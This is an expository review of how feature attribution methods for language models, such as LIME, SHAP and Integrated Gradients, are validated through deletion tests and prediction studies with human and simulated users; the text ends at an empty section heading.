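# Validating feature attribution methods for language models with human and simulated users

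## What a feature attribution claims and how the claim can be checked

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Each method scores the parts of the input (words, phrases or sentences) by how much they influenced that output. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the text. Developers use the scores to find out why a language model put a false statement into a summary, and auditors use them to look for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer.

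The analysed model is the language model whose behaviour the scores should explain. Validating an attribution method can mean checking that the scores correctly describe that behaviour, or checking that people who read them understand the model better. Researchers can automate much of the work of checking correctness, but to test understanding they need either a person or a simulated user, which is a second model trained or prompted to take the person's place.

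### A worked example

Take a sentiment classifier, a model that outputs the probability that a film review is positive, and give it the review "slow but deeply moving". Suppose it returns 0.90. Delete one word, run the model again, and subtract the new probability from 0.90. Then put the word back and delete the next one. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" | Score of the deleted word |
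|---|---|---|
| slow but deeply moving | 0.90 | |
| but deeply moving | 0.95 | slow: −0.05 |
| slow deeply moving | 0.88 | but: +0.02 |
| slow but moving | 0.84 | deeply: +0.06 |
| slow but deeply | 0.35 | moving: +0.55 |

According to the attribution, "moving" contributed most to the model's verdict on this review, and "slow" counted slightly against it. This claim covers only the effect of deleting single words from this review on this model's output, not how the model uses "moving" in other sentences.

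Deleting words one at a time can also make important words look irrelevant, which is a well-known weakness of the method. Suppose a second review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the model returns 0.95 with both words, 0.93 with only one of them and 0.50 with neither. Each word then scores only 0.02, although deleting both lowers the output by 0.45.

### LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

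One remedy is to delete words in many combinations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text, typically thousands of times, and records the model's output each time. LIME represents each altered text as a list with a one for every word kept and a zero for every word removed. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the outputs from these lists, giving more weight to texts closer to the original and limiting how many words can have a non-zero coefficient. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send the model inputs and get back a number can run it.

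SHAP comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as players and the model's output as the payoff. Add the words to an empty text one after another, note how much the output moves when each word arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For M words, the score of word i is

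φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other words. In the "superb, wonderful" review, whichever word comes first raises the probability by 0.43 and the other adds 0.02, so each word scores 0.225. The two scores and the starting value of 0.50 add up to the model's 0.95. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of consistency conditions. The cost is steep, since twenty words already have more than a million subsets, and practical versions approximate. Kernel SHAP does it with a regression much like LIME's and only queries the model. Deep SHAP is faster on neural networks but passes contributions backwards through the layers, so it needs the model's internals.

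Integrated Gradients needs them too. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of those numbers changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal (for text, embeddings of all zeros), move in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

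IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A word's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding. In theory, all the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations usually approximate the integral well enough. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on a model offered only through a text interface.

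These methods can disagree even when none of them is in error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first number, because that number limits the result along the whole straight line from baseline to input. Shapley averaging splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective, which seems right. Proofs that a method is the only one satisfying certain axioms do not settle the choice, because a reader who does not accept the axioms has no reason to accept the scores. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then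 showed that several different sets of axioms each single it out within a class of methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical order).

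### What generated text adds

A classifier returns one number to explain, but a chatbot generates a paragraph one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The question "Which parts of the input mattered?" therefore has several possible meanings. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) lists five choices an analyst must make before the scores can be interpreted: the numerical score to explain, what to hold fixed, which output to explain, the process that generates it, and which features may receive credit.

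Nguyen gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black." into French and writes "Le chien est noir." If the model's own earlier words can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive credit, "black" gets the most. Both attribution maps are correct, but it is a mistake to read the first as showing which part of the prompt mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary could easily make it if the map gives most of the credit to the half-written summary. The source document would then seem not to be responsible, even though nobody has tested its influence.

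The effect is large enough to matter. Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on an open model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own tokens took 29 per cent of the total attribution and the question took 25 per cent, with the rest going to the system prompt and formatting markers. Restricting credit to the prompt also reordered the prompt's tokens (rank correlation 0.63 with the earlier order). Explaining a token's probability instead of its log probability reordered them too, bringing the correlation down to 0.47. These results come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may not carry over to long answers, although the same ambiguity will arise there.

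To explain a whole answer, the analyst must also reduce it to one number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that does this a scalarizer. The paper's system, MExGen, explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied document. When the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer computes the average log probability of the original answer's tokens given the document with part of it removed. When the model returns only text, MExGen has it generate a new answer from the incomplete document and measures that answer's similarity to the original.

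A text-only score based on similarity to the original answer measures influence on wording as well as on content. In one example, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing "and raised" from the document changes the answer to "She was born in Houston", and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4 although the new answer is still correct. For news summaries by a small model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 between scores from log probabilities and scores from various text-only measures.

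Long documents raise a further question, which is what counts as a feature. Scores for every word of a long article would be expensive to compute and hard to read. MExGen therefore works from coarse to fine:

1. It divides the document into large units such as sentences.
2. It scores them by dropping units and recomputing the scalarizer. The simplest version drops one unit at a time, exactly as in the film review. A LIME-like version, C-LIME, drops a few at once and limits the number of queries to a small multiple of the number of units. A SHAP-like version, L-SHAP, considers only combinations of neighbouring units.
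3. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1 and picks the units that are both above a threshold and among the k highest.
4. It splits only those into phrases or words and scores again.

The reader ends up with a mixture, fine-grained where the document mattered most and coarse elsewhere.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Once the question is fixed, the scores can be evaluated for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and for plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on keeping the two separate, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful. A judge who sees a risk prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation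 may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good. People who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation, so their judgement can only measure plausibility. Users' success at a task is also unreliable evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

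The same trick would work when the task is to predict the model's output. A user who knows the correct answer and sees punctuation highlighted can guess that the model answered incorrectly. Better prediction therefore shows that the explanation carried usable information about the model's behaviour, but not that the highlighted words drove the output.

Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an attribution with it. Every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

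### What a deletion test measures

The usual proxy for feature attribution is a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked words and measures how far the output moves. In the film review, removing "moving" cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, a large drop that counts in the attribution's favour. Researchers call the size of this drop comprehensiveness. A companion measure, sufficiency, tests whether the output stays similar when only the top-ranked words are kept. Many studies remove progressively more of the text and compute the area under the resulting curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for up to 20 per cent of the tokens. For one summarisation model, C-LIME reached 13.6, against 9.4 for an existing SHAP implementation that they had adapted to score whole outputs.

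Deleting words can distort the result because a text with holes in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned early on that the output may then fall for that reason alone. Softer tests try to avoid this problem by keeping each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests are biased towards methods that give high scores to most words. Such methods can look more faithful simply because the model receives more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

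For generated text, Nguyen also requires the test to remove only eligible features and re-score the original answer, since letting the model write a new one would measure something else. The test can also be circular, because scores that come from deleting single words will do well, by construction, on a test that deletes a single word and measures the same quantity.

Even a sound deletion test uses only the ranking of features and the analysed model, and nobody has to read the explanation. The result would be the same if the scores were printed as three hundred decimals in a spreadsheet or coloured too faintly to see. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that faithfulness metrics assess internal properties of an explanation and leave open whether it is useful to anyone.

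How much a reader learns from an explanation also depends on what they already knew. Almost anyone would guess that a classifier calls "slow but deeply moving" positive because of "moving", so highlighting that word may be perfectly faithful and still teach the reader nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94 per cent of unseen examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. That explanation changes what a reader expects the model to do elsewhere, yet a deletion test could give it the same score as the highlight on "moving". In a related result, participants in a user study by Monteiro Paes and colleagues preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, although deletion tests had hardly separated the two.

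### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions can be trusted when several methods agree on them, using features inside a model instead of words in its input. GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model, read film reviews while a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, re-expressed its internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained a small neural classifier on these features and scored 116 of them with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they changed each feature directly and measured how much GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

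The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but much less well with the measured effects. The best correlation with the size of the effect was 0.28, and no method predicted its direction detectably better than chance. In a further check with edited sentences, the attributions identified the features that responded when the researchers added a sentiment-bearing clause (0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) but not when they deleted a sentiment word (0.52).

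The mismatch may come partly from the experiment's design. The attributions explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output, so in Nguyen's terms they used different scores. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about word-level attribution in a large current model. The warning about agreement still holds, because methods that share gradients, baselines or ways of removing a feature can also share errors.

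### Three kinds of evaluation, and the place of the simulated user

If neither a deletion test nor a second method can show that an explanation helps, it has to be tested with users. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their actual work, such as doctors making diagnoses. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that language researchers rarely attempt it.

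A human-grounded experiment uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or work out what change to the input would alter the output. In forward simulation, they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to choosing the better explanation, because that task collects opinions. In forward simulation, the researcher can check participants' predictions against the model's actual output.

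A functionally grounded evaluation uses no people at all and relies on some formal stand-in for quality. Deletion tests belong here.

Evaluation with a simulated user is strictly functionally grounded, since no human takes part. But its task, forward simulation, comes from human-grounded evaluation, so it is a different sort of proxy from a deletion test. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) makes the same distinction between protocols in which people predict a model's output and later versions in which one model learns from another's attributions. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models on exactly the information that a study participant would see and measured how well they answered the participant's questions. They intended the results to help researchers choose which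 explanations to test with people, not to replace those tests.

The classification matters because Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. A simulated user therefore needs to be validated against people doing the same task. Both people and simulated users can take a test of simulatability, which is how well a user predicts the analysed model's outputs when given explanations. The quantity to compare is the simulation gain, which is the improvement over the same user's predictions without explanations.

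## Setting the prediction task, the controls and the score

Designing a prediction test for people and simulated users involves choosing the inputs, when the user sees an explanation, the control conditions and the score. A poor choice of any of these can produce a gain unrelated to the explanations or hide a real one.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In a forward simulation with the film-review classifier, a participant might study a few reviews with their highlights and the model's classifications. They would then read a new review, "superb cast, dreary script", and guess whether the model will classify it as positive.

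In counterfactual simulation, the researcher changes an input whose output the user already knows, and the user predicts the new output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which their classifier had labeled positive, and changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME had scored "funny" and "moment" as strongly positive and "sucks" as mildly negative (−0.23). From those scores, a user could reason that the positive words were still there and that "bothers" would count about as much as "sucks", and so correctly predict that the output would stay positive.

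In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, participants had to find the change themselves. Hase and Bansal switched to prediction because it is easier to run at scale. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) moved back towards the original idea by also having participants edit a text to lower the model's confidence.

The choice between the two tasks matters for feature attribution because an attribution describes a single input. Counterfactual simulation stays close to that input. Forward simulation requires the user to generalise from several attributions to an unrelated text, which is more than a single attribution is meant to support.

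Altering inputs with automatic word swaps produces phrases like "looks a funny moment", which no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal accept such inputs because the model will still do something with them, and they want to assess all of its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use real data instead. They study free-text explanations that models give of their own answers, and in place of an edited patient record they use another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.

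They also warn against straying too far from the original question, using an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the user needs to know what weight the model would give for the bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

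### Simulation gain

The formula for the score is

simulation gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations,

where accuracy is the share of predictions that match the analysed model's output. A user who predicts 14 of 20 outputs without explanations and 16 of 20 with them has a gain of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. A positive gain means that the explanations helped the user predict, by whatever route. Zero means no net benefit, and a negative value means that the explanations misled or distracted the user.

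A net gain can hide changes in both directions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned attribution scores into short sentences and gave them to a simulated user, which had to predict a model's answer to a second question about the same Wikipedia passage. When the explanation named only the top-scoring word, 58 of 1,204 predictions about a Llama model changed from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. The net gain was −0.3 points, although a tenth of the predictions had changed. When the explanation quoted the top-scoring sentence, 265 predictions improved and 61 got worse, for a net gain of 16.9 points. Reporting both counts takes no extra work and distinguishes an explanation that users ignore from one that helps and harms equally often.

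A gain is also hard to compare across tasks, because a user who already scores 90 per cent has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the room that is left:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove, so a value of 1 means that they removed every error. A rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent and a rise from 90 to 92.5 per cent both give 0.25. For the self-explanations of 18 models, raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points corresponded to normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

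Normalising magnifies noise when the divisor is small. A predictor may also be unable to reach a value of 1 if the analysed model answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always named the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for one model and 91.0 per cent for the other. The measured values were about 35 per cent for both, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

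### When to show the explanation

If the user sees an explanation of the same output they must predict, the explanation may reveal the answer, which is called label leakage. Hase and Bansal point out that a standard LIME display includes the predicted probability. SHAP scores leak the answer less obviously, because a user who sees all the scores and the starting value can add them up to get the model's output. Colours also leak it if green stands for "positive" and red for "negative", because the user can predict the output from whichever colour dominates.

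One way to set up the prediction task is to show explanations on learning examples and withhold them on test items. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues reduced this burden by inserting one test item after every two learning examples. A simulated user can keep the explained examples in its prompt, as in the *ALMANACS* benchmark by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), so a design that relies on memory may put people at a disadvantage unrelated to the explanations.

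Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed highlights on the test items. Their participants read the beginning of a sentence and two candidate next words, and picked the one that GPT-2 had predicted. Yin and Neubig consider leakage a minor concern for highlights, and want to know whether an explanation helps the user with an individual case. Their argument is reasonable for their display, where colours show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of the model's choice, but not which word the model chose. It would not cover a two-class display with one colour per class.

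The conflict is milder in counterfactual simulation. The user already knows the model's output for the original input, so the researcher can keep the explanation of that output on screen while the user predicts the output for the edited input. The explanation can still reveal the new output when the edit changes nothing important, but the user must first judge that the edit is unimportant.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

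Free-text explanations leak so often that removing the leaking ones would leave little to study. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another. They do not regard leaking as a fault in itself. Their aim is to stop it from dominating the score, and their method has four steps:

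1. A simulated user predicts each output from the explanation alone, without the input. If it succeeds, the item counts as leaking.
2. The same simulated user predicts each output from the input alone, and again from the input and explanation together.
3. The researcher computes the simulation gain separately for leaking items (LAS₁) and non-leaking items (LAS₀).
4. The final score is the plain average, LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), however many items each group contains.

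Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items leak and show a gain of 12 points, while the other 100 show a loss of 8. The ordinary gain is 10 points, and the adjusted score is 2.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Hase and colleagues' simulated user predicted 90.1 per cent of answers with human-written explanations and 92.3 per cent with explanations from one of the models they tested. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, with margins of error of about 4 points, because the model's explanations had mostly restated its answers.

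The split depends on the test for leakage, which counts a lucky guess as a leak. With two possible outputs, an explanation that conveys nothing will count as leaking about half the time. The test also misses real leaks. Three of the researchers took the simulated user's place and could name the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulated user had classed as non-leaking. Weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally also adds noise, since the 3 per cent of items that do not leak in the second dataset supply half of its score.

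Leakage is also harder to judge for highlights, because they consist of words from the input. Anyone who sees only "moving" will guess "positive", so the item counts as leaking, yet "moving" is the evidence that the attribution is supposed to identify. For feature attribution, it is therefore better to withhold explanations on test items or use counterfactual inputs. Replacing the class names with neutral labels can still leak the answer, since Poché and colleagues found that explanations can reveal which label stands for which class.

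### Controls

The control without explanations has to match the main condition in everything else. In counterfactual simulation, for instance, both groups need to know the model's original output, or the measured gain from explanations will include the gain from knowing that output.

Hase and Bansal used each participant as their own control, which removes differences in ability. They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but by then participants had also read the learning examples twice and seen the test items before. Adding a group that repeats both rounds without explanations would show how much practice contributes. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning the control and explanation conditions to separate groups of about 25 people, but this introduces more variation between the groups. A simulated user that starts afresh with every prompt has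 no practice effect.

A random-highlight control tests whether it matters which words the method picks. Highlighting may help because it makes people read more attentively. To rule this out, the researcher can shuffle the real scores among the words, which keeps the number and strength of the highlights the same. Hong and Roth ran a version of this control with sentences. Quoting a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised exact-match accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 points for the sentence with the highest attribution score.

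The random control was useful because it showed that even a random sentence helped the simulated user, which should not have happened if the benefit came only from the attribution. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts included both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so any quoted sentence probably helped by supplying text the user otherwise lacked. The top-scoring sentence clearly did better than a random one, but some of that advantage may also come from its content. Giving the user the passage in both conditions would show how much.

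A placebo imitates a complete explanation without describing the analysed model. The closest test in the literature is by Mayne and colleagues, who replaced each model's self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from levels of 30 to 36 per cent. Hong and Roth found something similar with step-by-step reasoning. A Llama model's reasoning improved prediction of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

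So most of the benefit in these studies did not depend on the explanation coming from the model it was supposed to explain. That benefit still has some value, because two models that give the same answer may have used the same criteria, which would make a swapped explanation partly true. But only the difference between own and swapped explanations can safely count as specific to the analysed model. For feature attribution, the equivalent control, which neither study tried, would show highlights computed for a second model on the same text.

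### Sampling the analysed model's errors

Most users have a task prior, meaning prior knowledge of the task. If a classifier is right about 95 per cent of film reviews, a participant who judges every review correctly will predict 95 per cent of its outputs without learning anything about the classifier. Only reviews that the classifier gets wrong, or that have no clearly correct answer, can distinguish knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the task.

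Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so a participant who always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure that the altered input had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the original prediction. They told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

Balancing weakens the task prior but does not remove it. Poché and colleagues balanced their items in the same way and gave simulated users only the task description and the class names. On several datasets, the users still predicted more than 70 per cent of outputs. Even if they predicted every correct output, they must also have predicted at least 40 per cent of the errors, so the simulated users and the analysed model often made the same mistakes. On IMDB film reviews, simulated users gave the correct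 label almost every time, whatever explanations they received. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling errors and choosing tasks that a user cannot easily solve from prior knowledge.

A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time has to process about 5,000 labelled texts to yield 100 errors. The balanced sample also overrepresents errors, so a researcher who wants to know how much explanations help in ordinary use should compute the gain separately for correct and incorrect outputs and weight each gain by how often that kind of output really occurs.

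A harder task can also hide differences between explanations. Arora and colleagues used models that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People score about 60 per cent on this task and the models almost 90. Participants therefore had few preconceptions, but they predicted the models' answers with only 53 to 61 per cent accuracy, against 50 for guessing. No explanation detectably improved their accuracy. This is a floor effect, in which the task is so hard for everyone that good and bad explanations get the same score. The editing task in the same study did distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The IMDB result shows the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, in which predictions follow the correct label so closely that explanations can hardly change them. A small pilot without explanations can reveal either effect before the main experiment.

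### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose that users predict 61.4 per cent of outputs without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them. To detect a difference between two separate groups, a study needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgments in each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of a false alarm when explanations have no effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Here the bracket comes to 0.469 and the squared difference to 0.0004, so n is about 9,200.

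| Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Independent judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 61.4% | 63.4% | about 9,200 |
| 61.4% | 66.4% | about 1,450 |
| 61.4% | 71.4% | about 350 |
| 61.4% | 76.4% | about 145 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many responses. Hase and Bansal collected between 179 and 320 responses for each method on each type of data, enough to detect a large effect but not one of 2 points. They estimated that LIME produced a gain of 1.0 point on film reviews, plus or minus 9.6, which is compatible with both real harm and a substantial benefit, and they advise caution.

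The table assumes independent judgments, but judgments in experiments with people are rarely independent. One participant may be good at the task and another careless, so twenty answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from twenty people. A common correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 9,200 judgments become about 17,900, or some 900 people per condition, and the 145 become about 283.

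A study can also have too few items. If a thousand people judge the same ten reviews, the study measures the effect on those reviews very precisely but provides little evidence about others. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by resampling both participants and items when they computed their margins of error. Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews and included the cohort in their statistical model. They estimated LIME's effect on prediction accuracy at zero, with an interval from −5.5 to 5.4 points, so even this larger study could not exclude a gain of 5 points.

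Judgments from simulated users cost little, but the number of distinct items limits the sample size, because running the same prompt a hundred times adds no new items. The same simulated user can predict every item with and without the explanation, so the predictions can easily be paired. The comparison then depends only on the predictions that change. If 10 per cent change, as with Hong and Roth's single-word explanations, about 2,000 items would be enough to detect a gain of 2 points.

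### What a gain implies about faithfulness

Mills and colleagues state that a totally faithful and complete explanation would, by definition, allow accurate prediction of the model's behavior on new inputs, so an explanation must allow such prediction to be both. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) also accepts forward and counterfactual simulation as evidence about faithfulness, with caveats.

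The word "complete" matters because feature attributions almost never are. In another of Hase and Bansal's examples, the classifier labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Changing three words, including "human" to "devoid", made the prediction negative. LIME had scored all three original words below 0.04, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants saw explanations from the various methods. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME missed features that the output needed. But LIME's scores describe the effect of removing words, not of adding "devoid", so they can be accurate and still be useless for predicting the effect of a replacement. A gain of zero therefore does not prove that an attribution is unfaithful. It may also reflect a ceiling, a confusing display or too few participants.

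A positive gain does not prove that an attribution is faithful. Arora and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, and it matched BERT's output on 88 per cent of a large set of reviews. Lists of the imitator's most influential words, shown with its highlights, helped people lower BERT's confidence on later reviews, while LIME and Integrated Gradients applied to BERT itself did not. The imitator's word weights accurately describe the imitator and give useful information about what BERT tends to output, but BERT may compute its answers differently.

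Mayne and colleagues nevertheless use normalised gain to measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. That principle is sound, but their metric relies on the converse, that an explanation which helps an observer predict is faithful. Their swap control partly addresses this problem by isolating what a model's own explanation adds. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) makes the more practical objection that researchers can hardly ensure that people use the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world, and concludes that faithfulness needs to be measured separately. For feature attribution, that means running a deletion test on the same items that the users judged.

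## Experiments in which people predict the model

Four experiments published between 2019 and 2022 supply much of the direct evidence on whether text attributions help people predict a model. The earliest was Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, followed by experiments by Hase and Bansal, Arora and colleagues, and Yin and Neubig. The models they analysed are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. The experiments are still useful for showing how people use attributions and which tasks reveal a benefit.

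| Experiment | Analysed model | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | Small convolutional classifiers for product reviews and scientific abstracts | 367 online workers; 121 graduates and postgraduates | Name the class from a few fragments; two further tasks |
| Hase and Bansal | Recurrent classifier for film reviews; small network for census records | 32 undergraduates | Predict outputs before and after seeing explanations |
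| Arora and colleagues | Word-weight classifier and BERT, both for hotel reviews | 173 online workers | Predict the output, then edit the review to change it |
| Yin and Neubig | GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters | 10 graduate students | Choose which of two next words the model preferred |

### Naming the class from a few fragments

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect informative sequences of two to four words. One sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, and the other sorted abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. Nine methods each picked up to three fragments per text, with two picking at random as controls. The others included LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. Two more were built for convolutional networks: Grad-CAM-Text, which uses gradients,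 and decision trees that approximate the classifier's final layers.

In the task closest to forward simulation, participants saw only the fragments, not the full text, and named the text's class. The method gained 1 point when a confident answer matched the classifier's output and 0.5 points when an unsure answer did. It lost the same amounts for mismatches, so a method that gave participants no useful information would average about zero. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts.

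| Method | Product reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| LRP, single words | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Random single words | 0.06 | 0.07 |

LIME still scored 0.64 on texts the classifier got wrong, so participants who saw its words usually chose the same wrong class. Single-word LRP dropped to −0.01 on misclassified reviews.

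In the task that produced these impressive scores, participants predicted the output from the explanation alone, which is also the first step of the leakage test that Hase and colleagues later used. A high score means that the fragments reveal the output. LIME picks words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, and with an accurate classifier such words tend to suggest that class to a reader. Participants could therefore infer the output without learning anything that would help them with the next review.

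The advantage mostly disappeared in the other two tasks. In one, participants saw the same text twice, with highlights for two classifiers, one of them deliberately worse, and chose the more reasonable classifier. For product reviews, where the researchers had stopped the worse classifier's training early, no method did detectably better than random highlights. For abstracts, where the worse classifier had trained on narrow subfields, phrase-level LRP reached 0.24 when both classifiers were right, but no method was clearly best when both were wrong.

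The remaining task used texts the classifier was unsure about. Participants saw its probabilities and the fragments for and against its answer, then guessed the true class. They mostly followed the classifier. With LIME, for example, they scored 0.50 on reviews when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. Sometimes the fragments exposed an error. When the classifier labelled a computer science abstract as physics, LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning, and the participant confidently answered computer science. This is useful for checking the classifier's work, but the participant was predicting the true class rather than the classifier's answer.

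### Predicting new outputs

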